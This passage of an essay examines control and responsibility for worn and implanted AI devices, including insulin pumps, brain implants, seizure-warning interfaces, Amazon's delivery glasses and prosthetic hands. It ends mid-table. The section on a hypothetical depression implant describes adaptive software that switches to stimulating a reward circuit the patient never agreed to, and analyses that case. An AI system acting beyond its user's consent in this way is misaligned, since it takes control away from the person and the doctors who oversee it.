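
Isolating the effect of wearing a device requires keeping the advice and its timing the same and changing only the device. For example, people could estimate the ages of buildings from photographs while a recorded voice gave advice. One group would hear it through an earbud, and another through a loudspeaker on the table at the same volume. A third group would wear a silent earbud and hear the loudspeaker, to separate the effect of having something in the ear from that of hearing a voice there.

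Within each group, the voice would suggest a high age to some people and a low age to others for the same building. The experimenter could then calculate the influence of the advice:

influence = (average estimate after high advice − average estimate after low advice) / (high advice − low advice)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the advice, and 1 means that their estimates moved fully with it. If the voice suggests 180 years to some people and 100 to others, the suggestions differ by 80 years. If the two groups' average estimates are then 150 and 110, they differ by 40 years, so the influence is 40/80, or 0.5.

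People could be strongly influenced by the voice and still be in control of their judgement, because its advice might deserve to be followed. The voice should therefore sometimes give a good reason and sometimes a bad one that a careful person could reject, such as praising the original stonework of a building plainly made of concrete. If the earbud increased the influence of bad reasons more than that of good ones, wearing it would have weakened people's judgement. Participants could also rate how much each estimate felt like their own, which would show whether they noticed the voice's influence.

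Half of each group should hear the advice unprompted, and the other half only when they press a button. The experiment should run for several weeks, because Rosenberg predicts that trust will grow as the assistant proves useful. A similar test for glasses could compare a label shown beside an object in the wearer's view with the same label on a handheld tablet.

If unprompted advice were more influential but the earbud and the loudspeaker had the same effect, the case for special rules on wearables would be weak. Rosenberg's proposed limits on closed loops would then make just as much sense for external devices such as phones and kitchen speakers.

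## Can the wearer stop, change or give up the system?

A person can control everything her device does today but have no say in whether it works next year. For example, the user of a prosthetic hand may direct every grasp, while the maker decides how long to supply parts and software. A wearer can also leave individual actions to the device and still be able to change or stop it. An insulin pump that adjusts itself every five minutes makes almost a hundred adjustments while its user sleeps, but she may have chosen its target, know how to pause it, and keep insulin pens in the fridge in case she wants to stop using it.

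Control over the system as a whole includes being able to pause it, set its goals, change how it works and live without it. The wearer of a muscle stimulator may have only a fraction of a second to stop a movement, whereas these decisions can take minutes or months. However, a doctor, an employer or the company that runs the software may make them instead of the wearer.

### A pump that adjusts its own dose

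People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers the level of glucose in the blood. Too little insulin damages the body, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, a drop in glucose that can lead to confusion or unconsciousness. Automated insulin delivery takes over many of the decisions about dosing. As Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, these systems combine a sensor, a pump and software in a closed loop:

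1. **Sense.** A sensor worn on the body measures glucose continuously.
2. **Predict.** The software estimates where glucose is heading, usually over the next 30 to 60 minutes.
3. **Dose.** The pump changes its background flow of insulin or gives a tiny extra dose, commonly every five minutes.

In nearly all current automated insulin delivery systems, the wearer still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet Bionic Pancreas needs only the wearer's body weight at setup and a rough description of each meal after that.

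The MiniMed 780G pump uses a type of software called a proportional-integral-derivative controller. In its textbook form, the rule is:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

Here u is the change in insulin flow, and e is the current glucose level minus the target. The three terms respond to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. The K values set the strength of each response.

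Suppose a woman's glucose is steady at 140 mg/dL and her target is 110. The error e is +30, so the first term increases her insulin. She then decides to go for a run, which will lower her glucose, so she raises the target to 150. The error becomes −10, and the first term now reduces her insulin at the same glucose reading. The pump's behaviour changed with her intention, as actual control requires.

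She has different amounts of control over each part of the arrangement:

| Decision | What the wearer can do | What she cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause it | Turn off automatic dosing | Take back insulin that the pump has already delivered |
| Set its goal | Adjust the target on some systems, or choose an exercise mode | Choose a target outside the permitted range |
| Change how it works | Enter meals and use special settings | Rewrite the algorithm of a commercial system |
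| Live without it | Return to manual dosing or injections | Stop taking insulin |

Some special settings are meant for times when the wearer cannot intervene. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* describes a sleep setting that keeps glucose within a narrower range overnight and pauses automatic correction doses.

### What trials and users report

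In the iDCL trial, 168 people aged 14 to 71 used either closed-loop control or a pump and sensor without it. According to *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes*, closed-loop control increased the share of time that glucose stayed in the recommended range from 61% to 71% over six months, or almost two and a half more hours a day.

Galeano and colleagues also describe a trial with 82 people whose average age was 71. Automation reduced the time they spent with low glucose from 2.57% to 1.58%, about 14 minutes less a day. They kept the automatic mode on more than 95% of the time, and all chose to continue with it afterwards. But trials have often excluded frail people and those with cognitive impairment, who may find it hardest to notice a fault and override the pump.

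Users seldom hand over control immediately. The people interviewed for *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* expected to disconnect or override the system whenever they had doubts. They closely checked its graphs for several weeks, in one case "sort of every five minutes". They came to trust it after seeing that its decisions made sense and that it responded to high and low glucose faster than they could. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* covers people whose system did not need them to dose for meals. Several had worried about giving up control, but all of them trusted the system by the end of eight weeks.

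More intervention does not always mean better control. Some participants in *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* overrode their system when they doubted it and later thought this was counterproductive. Galeano and colleagues also cite a trial in which 34 adults spent slightly more time in range when they described their meals roughly than when they counted carbohydrate precisely. An override can be valuable even if the wearer rarely uses it, because it lets her act on information the software lacks.

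To control the system, the wearer needs to understand what the software is about to do. *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes* describes a young person who looks at a small diamond on the pump's display before having a snack. Its colour shows whether the pump is reducing or stopping insulin because it predicts low glucose. The young person then decides whether to enter the snack or wait to see how the prediction changes.

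Users can trust a system too much, though. A 16-year-old in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* used to check the pump's readings by pricking her finger but now considers it "perfect". Such systems are imperfect, and *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* warns that users still need to be vigilant. The review also notes that people have few ways to tell the software how one day differs from another, and that they trust it least to handle exercise and meals.

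The insulin loop shows that a wearer can keep a great deal of control over a device that is attached to her body, senses continuously and acts without waiting for her approval. Its goal is a blood sugar level, a number she understands and can check with a separate blood test. It acts slowly enough for her to step in, and she has another way to get insulin if she gives it up. Its main weakness is that insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it, so if the pump has given too much, she has to eat sugar as well as stop the next dose.

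The nearest external counterpart is a phone app that recommends doses for her to inject herself. She would approve every dose, but the app could not help while she slept. Galeano and colleagues describe a trial of 30 older adults in which most of the benefit of automation came overnight. The pump helps her control her glucose better, although she has less control over each dose.

### A loop that can change a mood

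In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver current to part of the brain, most commonly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A clinician normally chooses the settings. In adaptive stimulation, software reads brain activity and adjusts the current itself, much as an insulin pump adjusts a dose. But changing the current may change how the patient moves or feels. Researchers are also studying adaptive stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

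*Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, X, whose implant treats depression. She has agreed to software that learns and adapts, and her doctors have told her that it will act on the brain's serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the software detects the start of a depressive episode and, for the first time, stimulates the dopamine reward system instead. The episode does not develop, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive, and has less self-control.

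X might be able to switch the implant off, but the change in mood that gives her a reason to do so also makes her less likely to want to. A woman who doubts her insulin pump can check her blood sugar with a finger prick, but X has no comparable way to test whether her good mood comes from the treatment she agreed to. Tesink and colleagues point out that a doctor and patient may both be able to stop the stimulation but not know what the software has done until the effects appear.

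An antidepressant tablet is a useful external comparison because it also alters mood. X cannot take a tablet back once she has swallowed it, but the next day's tablet contains the same drug, and she decides each morning whether to take it. The implant can change the treatment without a new decision from her or her doctor.

### The argument over mental rights

Tesink and colleagues ask whether the implant has infringed X's mental rights, her rights against interference with her mind. People usually hold such rights against other moral agents. If a cat urinates in a water tank and someone who drinks from it becomes delirious, the cat has interfered with the drinker's mind but has not infringed the drinker's rights. A doctor who deliberately stimulated X's reward system without her consent would have infringed her rights, but with adaptive software, no human chose the stimulation.

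The designer wrote the learning algorithm, but has less control over its decisions the more it learns. The doctor implanted the device, but did not choose the new pattern and may not have known about it. Tesink and colleagues therefore consider whether the implant itself could be the moral agent. On some accounts, a system qualifies if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings, adapts, and does things with moral consequences, even if it isn't conscious. Tesink and colleagues assume this view, but accept that many philosophers reject it. They add that the implant could infringe a right without deserving blame.

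One objection is that X consented to adaptive stimulation and therefore to whatever it did. The paper answers with the case of a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, sees something unrelated during the operation and performs another procedure on the spot, which the patient's consent did not cover. This is a strong reply because permission to adjust a treatment does not include permission to replace it with a different one. The reply works whether or not an implant can be a moral agent.

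The argument becomes less convincing when Tesink and colleagues consider how closely the implant and its user are connected. The implant can infringe her rights if they are two agents, but not if they form a single agent, because then there is no other party and the euphoria would be like a memory that comes to mind uninvited. If they act together only some of the time, the answer depends on whether they were doing so at that moment. Tesink and colleagues warn that this uncertainty could lead to too much protection or too little.

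On the single-agent view, X would lose protection as the implant became more involved in her thinking. This seems backwards, because philosophers who count Otto's notebook as part of his mind conclude that he has a stronger claim against people who tamper with it. X should not lose her claim just because the software that changed her mood was already inside her head.

A better approach is to look for the human decision that exposed X to the risk, even if no human made the adjustment itself. Tesink and colleagues doubt that designers could solve the problem by requiring a doctor's approval, because waiting could be harmful when the implant has to prevent a seizure. A fixed limit would avoid that delay by letting the software vary the current freely in the circuit X had agreed to, while making it unable to stimulate any other. Someone decides whether to include that limit, and X can reasonably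 object if they leave it out.

### One implant, different experiences

An implant can affect people's sense of control without stimulating the brain. In an Australian trial, fifteen people with severe epilepsy received a brain-computer interface that warned them when a seizure was likely. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each person's patterns, and a handheld unit displayed the prediction. The patient could then take medication or move to a safe place.

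*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six patients whose device warned them of seizures. Four felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 said, "I could push on and do what I wanted to do". Patient 6 could bake, shower and make decisions without constantly worrying about a seizure. She first thought of the device as an alien, but eventually said that "it became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

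For Patient 3, by contrast, the device was "always beeping and always red", and she said it made her feel she had no control. She had previously pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and now felt ill all the time instead of only during seizures. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

The implant gave Patient 3 information she could have used and took no choices away from her, but she found the information overwhelming. The beeping came from the unit outside her body, and a phone app that made the same predictions might have distressed her just as much. She might have coped better if she could have chosen when to hear the warnings, though they would then have been less useful for preventing injuries.

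Gilbert and colleagues recommend preparing patients for changes in how they see themselves, and suggest that doctors might decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle with their self-image in relation to their illness. Six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is or how accurate people's feelings of control were. Gilbert and colleagues treat Patient 6's remark that "nothing could stop me" as a possible sign of a distorted view of her abilities.

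### When other people end the arrangement

The magazine feature *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how a warning gave Leggett, a participant in this trial, time to leave the hairdresser and get safely into bed at home. She spoke of the device as a partner and said, "We were calibrated together."

The company behind the implant later failed, and participants could not keep it. For *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one woman over six years. She said that she could do more with the implant, and that she suffered lasting trauma after surgeons removed it. The removal was not her decision. The researchers describe her as having been "robbed" of abilities she had gained from the device, and regard the removal as a potential infringement of her rights. This is a single case, and interviews cannot separate grief for the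 device from the renewed fear of unpredictable seizures, though she lost something important either way.

Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, use the same case to point out that regulations do not make clear what a trial's sponsors and investigators owe people with implants after the trial ends. Consent before surgery cannot fully solve this, because nobody knows in advance how much the device will come to matter to the person receiving it. *Consent in flux* compares losing a brain-computer interface that feels like a mere tool to replacing a faulty keyboard, and argues that losing one that has become part of how a person acts is much more serious.

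The loss also depends on how big a part the device plays in a person's life. Ian Burkhart, who is paralysed, used a brain implant and a sleeve of electrodes to move his arm, and learned to play solos in the video game Guitar Hero. Funding ran out after seven and a half years, and he had the implant removed in 2021 (Medical Xpress, 2023). He called it "a sad time". But he had only used the system in a laboratory a couple of times a week, and his scalp had become infected around the connector.

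Users of Second Sight's retinal implants, which gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision, had the opposite problem, because the devices stayed in their bodies after support ended. *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, a 2026 essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recounts how the company collapsed financially in 2020 and left hundreds of patients without repairs or software updates. Their implants could still work, but if a part broke, they could lose their artificial vision and be left with a useless device in the eye.

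Losing a phone account or a cloud service can also be serious. A woman whose provider closes her account may lose family photographs, years of messages and the login for her bank. But she can buy another phone the same day and, if she has kept copies, restore much of what she lost. She can't buy a new retinal implant in a shop, and switching to another company's implant, if one existed, would require surgery. The decisive difference is how easily she can replace what she has lost. That doesn't always depend on how close the technology is to the body, since an earbud is easy to replace and a cloud service that holds the only copy of someone's work may not be.

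### Glasses that come with the job

Amazon's delivery glasses are far easier to remove than an implant, but an employer can penalise drivers for taking them off. The glasses show drivers which packages to collect and how to walk to the door. Amazon wants 5,000 drivers to wear them by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026). The glasses take a photograph every few seconds while the driver walks, and an AI system uses the pictures to map neighbourhoods.

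Drivers have some control over pausing Amazon's glasses. GeekWire reports that a switch on the controller turns off all the sensors. According to one driver, trainers tell people to use the privacy mode during bathroom breaks and near schools or military sites. But drivers do not decide what Amazon does with the images, and the company would not say how long it keeps them.

Amazon says that drivers can choose whether to wear its smart glasses. Fight for the Future, a campaign group, claims in *Tell Amazon* that the company will soon require them. Amazon is better placed to know its own policy, but even a voluntary policy may not give drivers much choice. Most work for contractors under pressure to finish their routes, and Amazon estimates that the glasses could save up to 30 minutes a shift (Inside Retail, *Inside Amazon's plan to hand its drivers smart glasses*, 2025). If managers began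 to plan routes on that assumption, a driver who didn't wear the glasses could fall half an hour behind. There is no report that managers have done this.

Amazon's delivery drivers may find external tools harder to escape than the company's smart glasses. Cybernews' *Workplace surveillance master Amazon rolls out smart delivery glasses for its drivers* describes cameras that continuously record drivers in most of the company's delivery vehicles, and an app that tracks their location and pace. A driver can take off the glasses but can't remove the van's camera and keep her job, so her employment contract limits her control more than wearing the device does.

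### Overrides and continued support

A manual override suits an insulin pump because the wearer can usually judge when to use it. For an implant that affects mood, an off switch alone is less reliable. X could name someone she trusts, such as her sister, to restore the last settings X approved. This would be safer than cutting off the current, which might bring back her depression. But it would also give another person power over her mood, so X should decide in advance when her sister may change the settings and be able to withdraw that permission.

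Overrides cannot help someone whose device is about to be removed or whose device's maker has closed. Before a trial begins, sponsors could set aside money to pay for repairs, batteries and medical care after it ends. Participants who benefit could then keep their implants for as long as this was medically safe. Burkhart's infection shows why a right to keep an implant cannot be absolute. The cost of the fund might stop some small companies from running trials, and people would then lose the chance to try their devices. But without a fund, participants bear much of the risk that the company will fail.

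### Putting the code in escrow

*Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* proposes a Neuro-Escrow Standard. A company seeking US approval for a high-risk neural interface would have to deposit its source code, its AI model's weights and the keys needed to build the software with a federal trust. If the company went bankrupt, ended support or shut down its servers, the material would enter the public domain so that other developers could maintain the device.

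The second part of the proposal would require basic functions such as walking, grasping and speaking to run on the device. In the essay's hypothetical example, set in 2029, a paralysed engineer named Julian is holding a cup of coffee when his exoskeleton fails to reach a licence server. His arms lock and the cup shatters on the floor. If the software had run on the device, he could have put the cup down and gone home. This rule seems more useful than escrow in an emergency, since it works immediately and does not depend on volunteers.

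Critics of open code worry that attackers could use it to find weaknesses. The essay argues that secrecy did not protect 465,000 pacemakers in which US regulators confirmed serious vulnerabilities in 2017. It also points to a 2022 trial in which an open-source insulin algorithm was safe and effective. The insulin example is encouraging, but diabetes is common, and many people with the skills to improve the software also depend on it. An implant with a few hundred users might attract no developers, and publishing its code would then expose flaws that nobody had the job of fixing.

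Code alone cannot replace a broken electrode or pay for surgery, so a useful escrow would also have to include hardware designs and a maintenance budget. With the patient's permission, it would need to include the settings that the software had learned from her. Without those settings, a new developer could restart a seizure-warning device, but the device might have to learn her brain's patterns again. The essay warns that companies might charge users more to walk faster at busy times, but its proposal does not include higher prices among the events that would release the code.

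UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It gives governments principles to follow, including respect for mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent. But it isn't legally binding, so it does not by itself give a patient the right to keep an implant or force a bankrupt company to repair one. Governments would have to turn the principles into conditions that apply before surgery. For instance, a public health service could refuse to buy an implant unless the maker had already paid an independent body to support it for ten years.

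## Is a body-worn AI a tool or a partner, and who is responsible for what it does?

Ruth has a prosthetic hand with a camera and software that helps choose its grip. One day the hand crushes a paper cup, and hot tea burns a colleague nearby. If the hand is a tool, it seems natural to blame Ruth, as people would if she had dropped the cup from tongs. If it is a partner, some of the blame might belong to the hand or to the company that made it.

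Responsibility for the burn depends mainly on who started the grip, who could have stopped it, and who knew or should have known that it might go wrong, and less on whether the hand is called a tool or a partner. Responsibility can therefore change from one spill to the next, even with the same hand. Wearing the hand doesn't necessarily make Ruth more responsible than she would be for a robot arm on the kitchen counter, though people may be quicker to blame her for the hand.

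### From a cane to a robot and back

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the philosopher Don Ihde described several ways people relate to technology. In an embodiment relation, a person acts or perceives through a device and pays it little attention. A blind man with a cane, for example, feels the kerb at its tip and hardly notices the handle in his palm. In an alterity relation, a person deals with the device as something separate that seems to act for itself, as when she watches a robot and waits for it.

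Experiments give some support to this description of the cane. *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* (Schofield, Battraw and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that using a cane enlarges the space around the body that the brain monitors closely. But cane users do not feel that the cane is part of their body, so acting through a device is different from feeling ownership of it.

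Ruth can move between the two relations within a minute. She reaches for a door handle, the hand closes as she expects, and she thinks only about the door. Then she reaches for an egg. The hand pauses while its software identifies the object, so she watches it and tilts her wrist to give the camera a better view. Once the hand is holding the egg gently, she goes back to thinking about breakfast. Her relation to an earbud can change in the same way. She hears a friend's amplified voice through it without noticing the device, until it interrupts with its own advice.

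Both devices remained the same kind of thing throughout that minute. Ihde's distinction describes how a person relates to a device at a particular moment, so it can't be used to decide who is responsible for what the device does. An experienced driver, for example, barely notices her car but is still responsible for where it goes.

People also treat software as a partner with little evidence that it is one. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) points out that people thank navigation systems for a safe arrival and express sympathy for robotic vacuum cleaners. The paper argues that AI has blurred the line between tools and partners, but it leaves open whether any AI system is an agent.

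### Four positions

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson deny that people collaborate with the machines they design, according to a summary by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn (*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, 2023). They argue that collaborators have similar status, in that each can act intentionally and take moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but at least one human always chose that goal, and that human's interests may differ from the user's. For instance, most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) adds that businesses exploit people's tendency to see machines as human.

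This position is useful for identifying who set the machine's aims. Otto's rewritten notebook entry looked like help from an assistant, but a café chain was paying for it. The position is less useful when the harm comes from how the machine pursues its aims. The user of the depression implant and her doctors had chosen its goal, but nobody had chosen the method that made her euphoric.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also prefers tools to teammates, but for reasons of design. Limerick and colleagues quote one of his rules for interfaces, "support an internal locus of control", because users want to feel in charge of a system that responds to them. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes his later framework for human-centred AI as based on safe, reliable and trustworthy interaction. In that framework, Shneiderman argues that a system can be highly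 automated and still give people a high level of control. For example, a phone's camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses what to photograph and when.

A prosthetic hand could follow the same pattern by adjusting its fingers while Ruth decides when to grasp and let go. But it would have to do more than make her feel in charge, since people can feel in charge of a cursor that moves at random.

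In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that a machine such as a self-driving car can have a limited kind of agency. It can pursue goals in a particular domain, respond to its surroundings and follow rules, but it can't answer for its actions as a responsible person can. He therefore describes the machine as acting under human supervision, and places responsibility with the people who set its goals, monitor it and can stop or update it. These may be the manufacturer's engineers rather than the person sitting in the car.

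Nyholm uses different vocabulary from Evans, Robbins and Bryson, but they all hold people responsible, not machines. The choice of words may still matter in practice. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo cite studies in which people who attributed more agency to an AI system felt less agency themselves, even though their control had not changed. Such people also tend to shift blame from themselves to the AI. Makers of prosthetic hands therefore have a good reason not to advertise them as teammates.

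Others treat the person and the machine as a joint agent, or at least judge what they do together. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that ethical analysis should cover the whole collaboration, because actions that are correct separately can have bad results together. Suppose Ruth starts to lower a cup of tea because it is too full, while the hand lifts it slightly because its sensors detect slipping. Both responses are sensible, but the combined movement spills the tea. The article recommends designing such systems so that the person and the machine can each monitor the other's actions well.

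That is good advice for preventing spills, but the colleague would still want to know whom to hold responsible. In the collection by Heinrichs and colleagues, Marco Stier considers a doctor and her diagnostic support software as a single coupled system. He concludes that a responsibility gap remains and is pessimistic about closing it. Treating the two as one agent lets us attribute the harm to that agent, but it does not determine which person should apologize, pay or change the design.

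### Pressing a key with a computer

Psychologists have studied whether people experience a machine as a partner by having them act with one. Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall published the best-known experiments in 2011. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes how they asked pairs of people to press a spacebar. In one experiment, either person could press first, and the other then had to press as fast as possible. The first press caused a tone 200 milliseconds later.

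Participants showed similar intentional binding whether they thought they or their partner had pressed first. But Limerick and colleagues report that when Obhi and Hall replaced the human partner with a computer, binding disappeared even for participants' own presses, which normally produce it.

Some researchers explain binding for a partner's actions with "we-agency", in which each person's sense of agency merges into a collective one. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) recommend abandoning this idea. They accept that people can feel agency over a partner's actions but find no evidence that people lose their individual sense of agency. In one experiment they describe, people who moved in synchrony felt they influenced each other but did not rate their own agency any lower. Le Besnerais and colleagues suggest that people's implicit feelings of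 agency for themselves and for their partner depend on each other, which would explain why both disappear when a machine replaces the partner.

A more recent experiment did not find this loss. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested 46 students in pairs. Each student held a small motorized arm and used it to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and the student estimated the delay.

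The students did this alone, with the other student and with a computer. When two students shared the cursor, it stayed halfway between their positions, and the motors pulled each student's hand towards it. This resembles the blending of commands in a prosthetic arm, with each partner's input weighted equally. But the computer partner chose a button at random, never switched to another, and compensated for whatever the student did. It pulled the student's hand through the press and left her only a little influence over the path.

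| Who moved the cursor | Mean rating of own agency, from −3 to +3 | Mean estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 518 ms |
| The student and a computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |

The estimates in the table are averages across the three delays. The type of partner had no significant overall effect on them. If shorter estimates always meant a stronger sense of agency, students would have felt about as much agency with the computer as alone, but they reported otherwise. Their ratings also matched their actual control much better than binding did.

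Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movement and its result are. In the human pairs, though, students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not, and they tended to be the ones who had led the movement. No comparable pattern appeared with the computer.

The experiment has weaknesses. Students always worked alone first, then with the computer, then with each other. When they shared control, their estimates moved towards the middle of the range, possibly because they were less sure. The result still makes binding a poor test of whether someone experiences an AI hand as a partner, though it does not refute the many earlier studies that used different tasks and compared binding with trials in which nobody acted. None of these experiments used a worn device.

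Treating AI as a partner may still suggest useful designs. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) argues that AI systems should display their intentions, because people cooperate better when they know each other's. It describes a study in which messages about an automated system's next action increased people's sense of control and their acceptance of the system. Ruth's hand could, for example, vibrate before closing. The signal would give her actual control only if it came early enough for her to cancel the grip.

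### A harm that nobody could control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, that person is usually the operator who misused it or the manufacturer who built it badly. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters after it leaves the factory, and eventually neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a child.

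Manufacturers have more control than this argument implies. As with the depression implant, the maker of Ruth's hand could set fixed limits on what the software may do, such as how hard the hand may squeeze near people, and would be responsible for leaving out an obvious limit. There will still be some harms that nobody could reasonably have prevented, as there are with machines that don't learn, but these are much rarer than harms that nobody predicted in detail.

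### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which underlies the idea of meaningful human control, helps to separate these cases. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that a person can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise, but only if she has what they call guidance control.

They imagine a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor does nothing. But if she had tried to go another way, he would have taken over and turned the car right anyway. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it to the right.

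The example shows why it matters which process produced a movement. Suppose Ruth closes her hand on a cup, and software would have closed it if she had not. If the software stayed idle, she guided the hand. The pre-emptive muscle stimulator, however, moved the finger before the wearer could, so she did not guide the movement, even when she intended the same tap.

According to Fischer and Ravizza, for the process behind an action to respond to reasons, the person must be able to recognize reasons for acting differently in a fairly consistent way and to act on at least some of them. For the process to be her own, she must have come to see herself as the source of what it produces and to accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for it.

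When an action has effects outside the body, Fischer and Ravizza also require those effects to depend on how the person moves. The software in Ruth's prosthetic hand belongs to the process that produces her movement if the hand is part of her body, or to the process that links her movement to its effects if the hand is a tool. Either way, she lacks guidance control if the hand crushes the cup whatever she does.

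After wearing the hand for years, Ruth may come to accept the way it moves as her own, much as a clumsy person learns to take care near glassware. An update that changes the grip overnight could undo this. She would have accepted responsibility for how the hand used to work, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a change nobody had told her about.

### Reading intentions and operating tools

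According to Heinrichs and colleagues, Charles Rathkopf argues that people should judge the culpability of someone acting through a brain-computer interface as they would if she were using any other complex tool. He rejects as muddled the idea that guidance control requires the interface to decode its user's intentions correctly.

This makes good sense for deliberate commands. We judge whether a crane operator was careless by what he knew about the controls and how he used them, not by whether the crane correctly detected his intentions. Similarly, a brain-computer interface user who knows that her cursor often drifts should take care before moving it near a button that deletes files.

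But a person cannot stop her brain activity the way a crane operator can take his hand off the lever. If an interface responded to a passing impulse, treating the interface as an ordinary tool could make her responsible for something she never decided to do. The comparison works best if the interface has something like a lever, such as a deliberate signal that switches it on.

Stephen Rainey argues in the same collection that an earlier choice to use a speech prosthesis does not by itself make someone responsible for the speech it produces. Responsibility depends more on how the content relates to the person's reasons. If the software turns a user's "I'm tired of waiting" into "I'm tired of you", her decision to switch it on that morning does not make her responsible for the insult. She might become responsible if she saw the sentence and did not correct it.

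### The person closest to the machine

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for what a system does despite having limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly in a situation they did not understand, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that people who blame only the pilots overlook how the automation had shaped their task and left them little practice for when it failed.

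*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* gives a simpler example. Mark operates a medical diagnostic system but has no medical training and does not understand how it reaches its conclusions. If it makes a mistake that harms a patient, he is the obvious person to blame because he was operating it. He could be legally liable, but he may not deserve moral blame.

A worn device could make this mistake more tempting because the wearer is so close to the machine. When a prosthetic hand crushes a cup, bystanders see the wearer's arm and hand, but not the software or the company that updated it the night before.

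Wearers can also make the opposite mistake. Schofield and colleagues describe a "blame cycle" in which people blame machines more as the machines become more autonomous, then get frustrated and blame them even more. People also tend to take credit for what goes well. Schofield and colleagues suggest that a wearer would forgive a prosthesis's errors more readily if it felt like part of her body and its actions felt like her own.

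That could help people who might otherwise give up on a useful device. But the same feeling could lead Ruth to apologize for a fault that the manufacturer should repair. A designer who wants her to be forgiving should also give her a record of which movements she commanded and which the software started. She could then feel comfortable with the hand and still show an investigator what happened.

### Feeling in control and deserving blame

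A person can be responsible for harm without feeling a sense of agency over it. A driver who glances at her phone and hits a cyclist may feel that the crash happened to her, but she is still to blame. Some psychologists connect the sense of agency closely with responsibility, and Le Besnerais and colleagues go too far in calling it a necessary condition of personal liability.

If responsibility required a sense of agency, a cruel order could leave nobody responsible for its result. Le Besnerais and colleagues report that people who act on a leader's orders show weaker binding, and that leaders show no binding for the final outcome of a follower's action. Pagliari and colleagues describe a reduced sense of agency both in people who received coercive instructions and in those who gave them. Coercion can excuse someone because a threat gives her strong reasons to obey, and it would do so even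 if she felt fully in control.

The absence of the feeling can still be useful evidence. If a wearer says that her arm moved by itself, an investigator should check the device's records to see whether the device moved it, just as they would inspect a car's brakes after a driver complained about them.

A sense of agency is not enough for blame either, because people can feel agency over something they did not cause. *Action and perception in social contexts* describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which two people moved a computer mouse together and either could stop it. Participants reported a high degree of agency over stops the other person had made if they had just heard the name of the object the cursor landed on.

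A person can deserve blame for something she decided to do, even if a machine carried it out before she could. Suppose a woman wearing a muscle stimulator decides to send a cruel message, and the device makes her finger press "send" sooner than she could have pressed it herself. She deserves criticism because she decided to send it, and that criticism would be just as fair if the tap didn't feel like her own action at all.

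### Three ways to spill the tea

Ruth's accident could have happened in several ways:

- **She starts the grip.** Ruth commands the hand to pick up the cup, and the software chooses the force. The cup buckles slowly over two seconds. If she commanded the hand to open, it would.
- **The software starts the grip.** Ruth is talking, with her hand beside the cup. The software wrongly infers that she wants it, and crushes it within a fifth of a second.
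- **She follows advice.** Ruth is holding the cup and controls the force herself. Her earbud tells her that the cup is slipping and that she should squeeze harder. She does, and the lid comes off.

The different positions lead to the following judgements:

| Position | She starts the grip | The software starts the grip | She follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|
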